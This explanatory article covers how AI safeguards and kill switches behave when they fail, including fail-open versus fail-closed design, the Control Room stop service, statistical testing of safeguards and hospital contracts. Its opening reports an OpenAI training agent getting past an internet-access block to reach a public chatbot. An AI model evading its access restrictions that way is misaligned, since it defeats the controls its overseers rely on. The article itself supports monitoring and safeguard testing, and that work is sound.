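Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run.

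In November OpenAI announced a system for stopping jobs faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central service that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The service would have removed some of the September delay, but not the time people took to decide. In a gate test, evaluators should start timing when the misconduct begins, as they do when a shuttle loses its network, and should run the drill with the night shift.

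Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if Control Room becomes unavailable, the system denies all requests to the models, which engineers call failing closed. This is the right choice for research, where a pause means lost time and money. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, not the service that outside customers use. But every safeguard on a public model also needs a rule for what happens when the safeguard is unavailable, and that rule is harder to choose when a hospital relies on the model.

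A safeguard that is available 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. If the service fails open and keeps answering, an attacker who tries every hour will eventually reach the model without the safeguard. If it fails closed and stops answering, an emergency department that handles 60 cases an hour will triage more than 500 of them a year without the assistant, in addition to any affected by ordinary outages. The safest arrangement is for the model to fail closed and for the hospital to have staff who can work without it, so testers have to check both the shutdown and the staff's ability to cope.

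The developer's half can run on a separate copy of the service. With the service under heavy load, testers switch off each safeguard in turn and send harmless requests that the safeguard should block. If the service blocks 299 in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that it lets through fewer than one in 100. They should repeat the test with the safeguard running slowly or losing every other message, since a partial failure may never trigger the rule for handling a complete failure.

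Tests in degraded conditions should also switch off any component that several safeguards share. OpenAI relies on layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can prevent or limit the harm, but two layers that use the same login service can fail together.

The hospital's part is to run the drill it already needs for a provider outage. Its contract should require the provider to say whether each safeguard fails open (the assistant keeps answering) or closed (it stops), and to give notice before changing that. Otherwise, the provider could switch a safeguard from open to closed to protect the public, and the hospital could lose its assistant during the next fault after approving staffing that assumed the assistant would keep answering.
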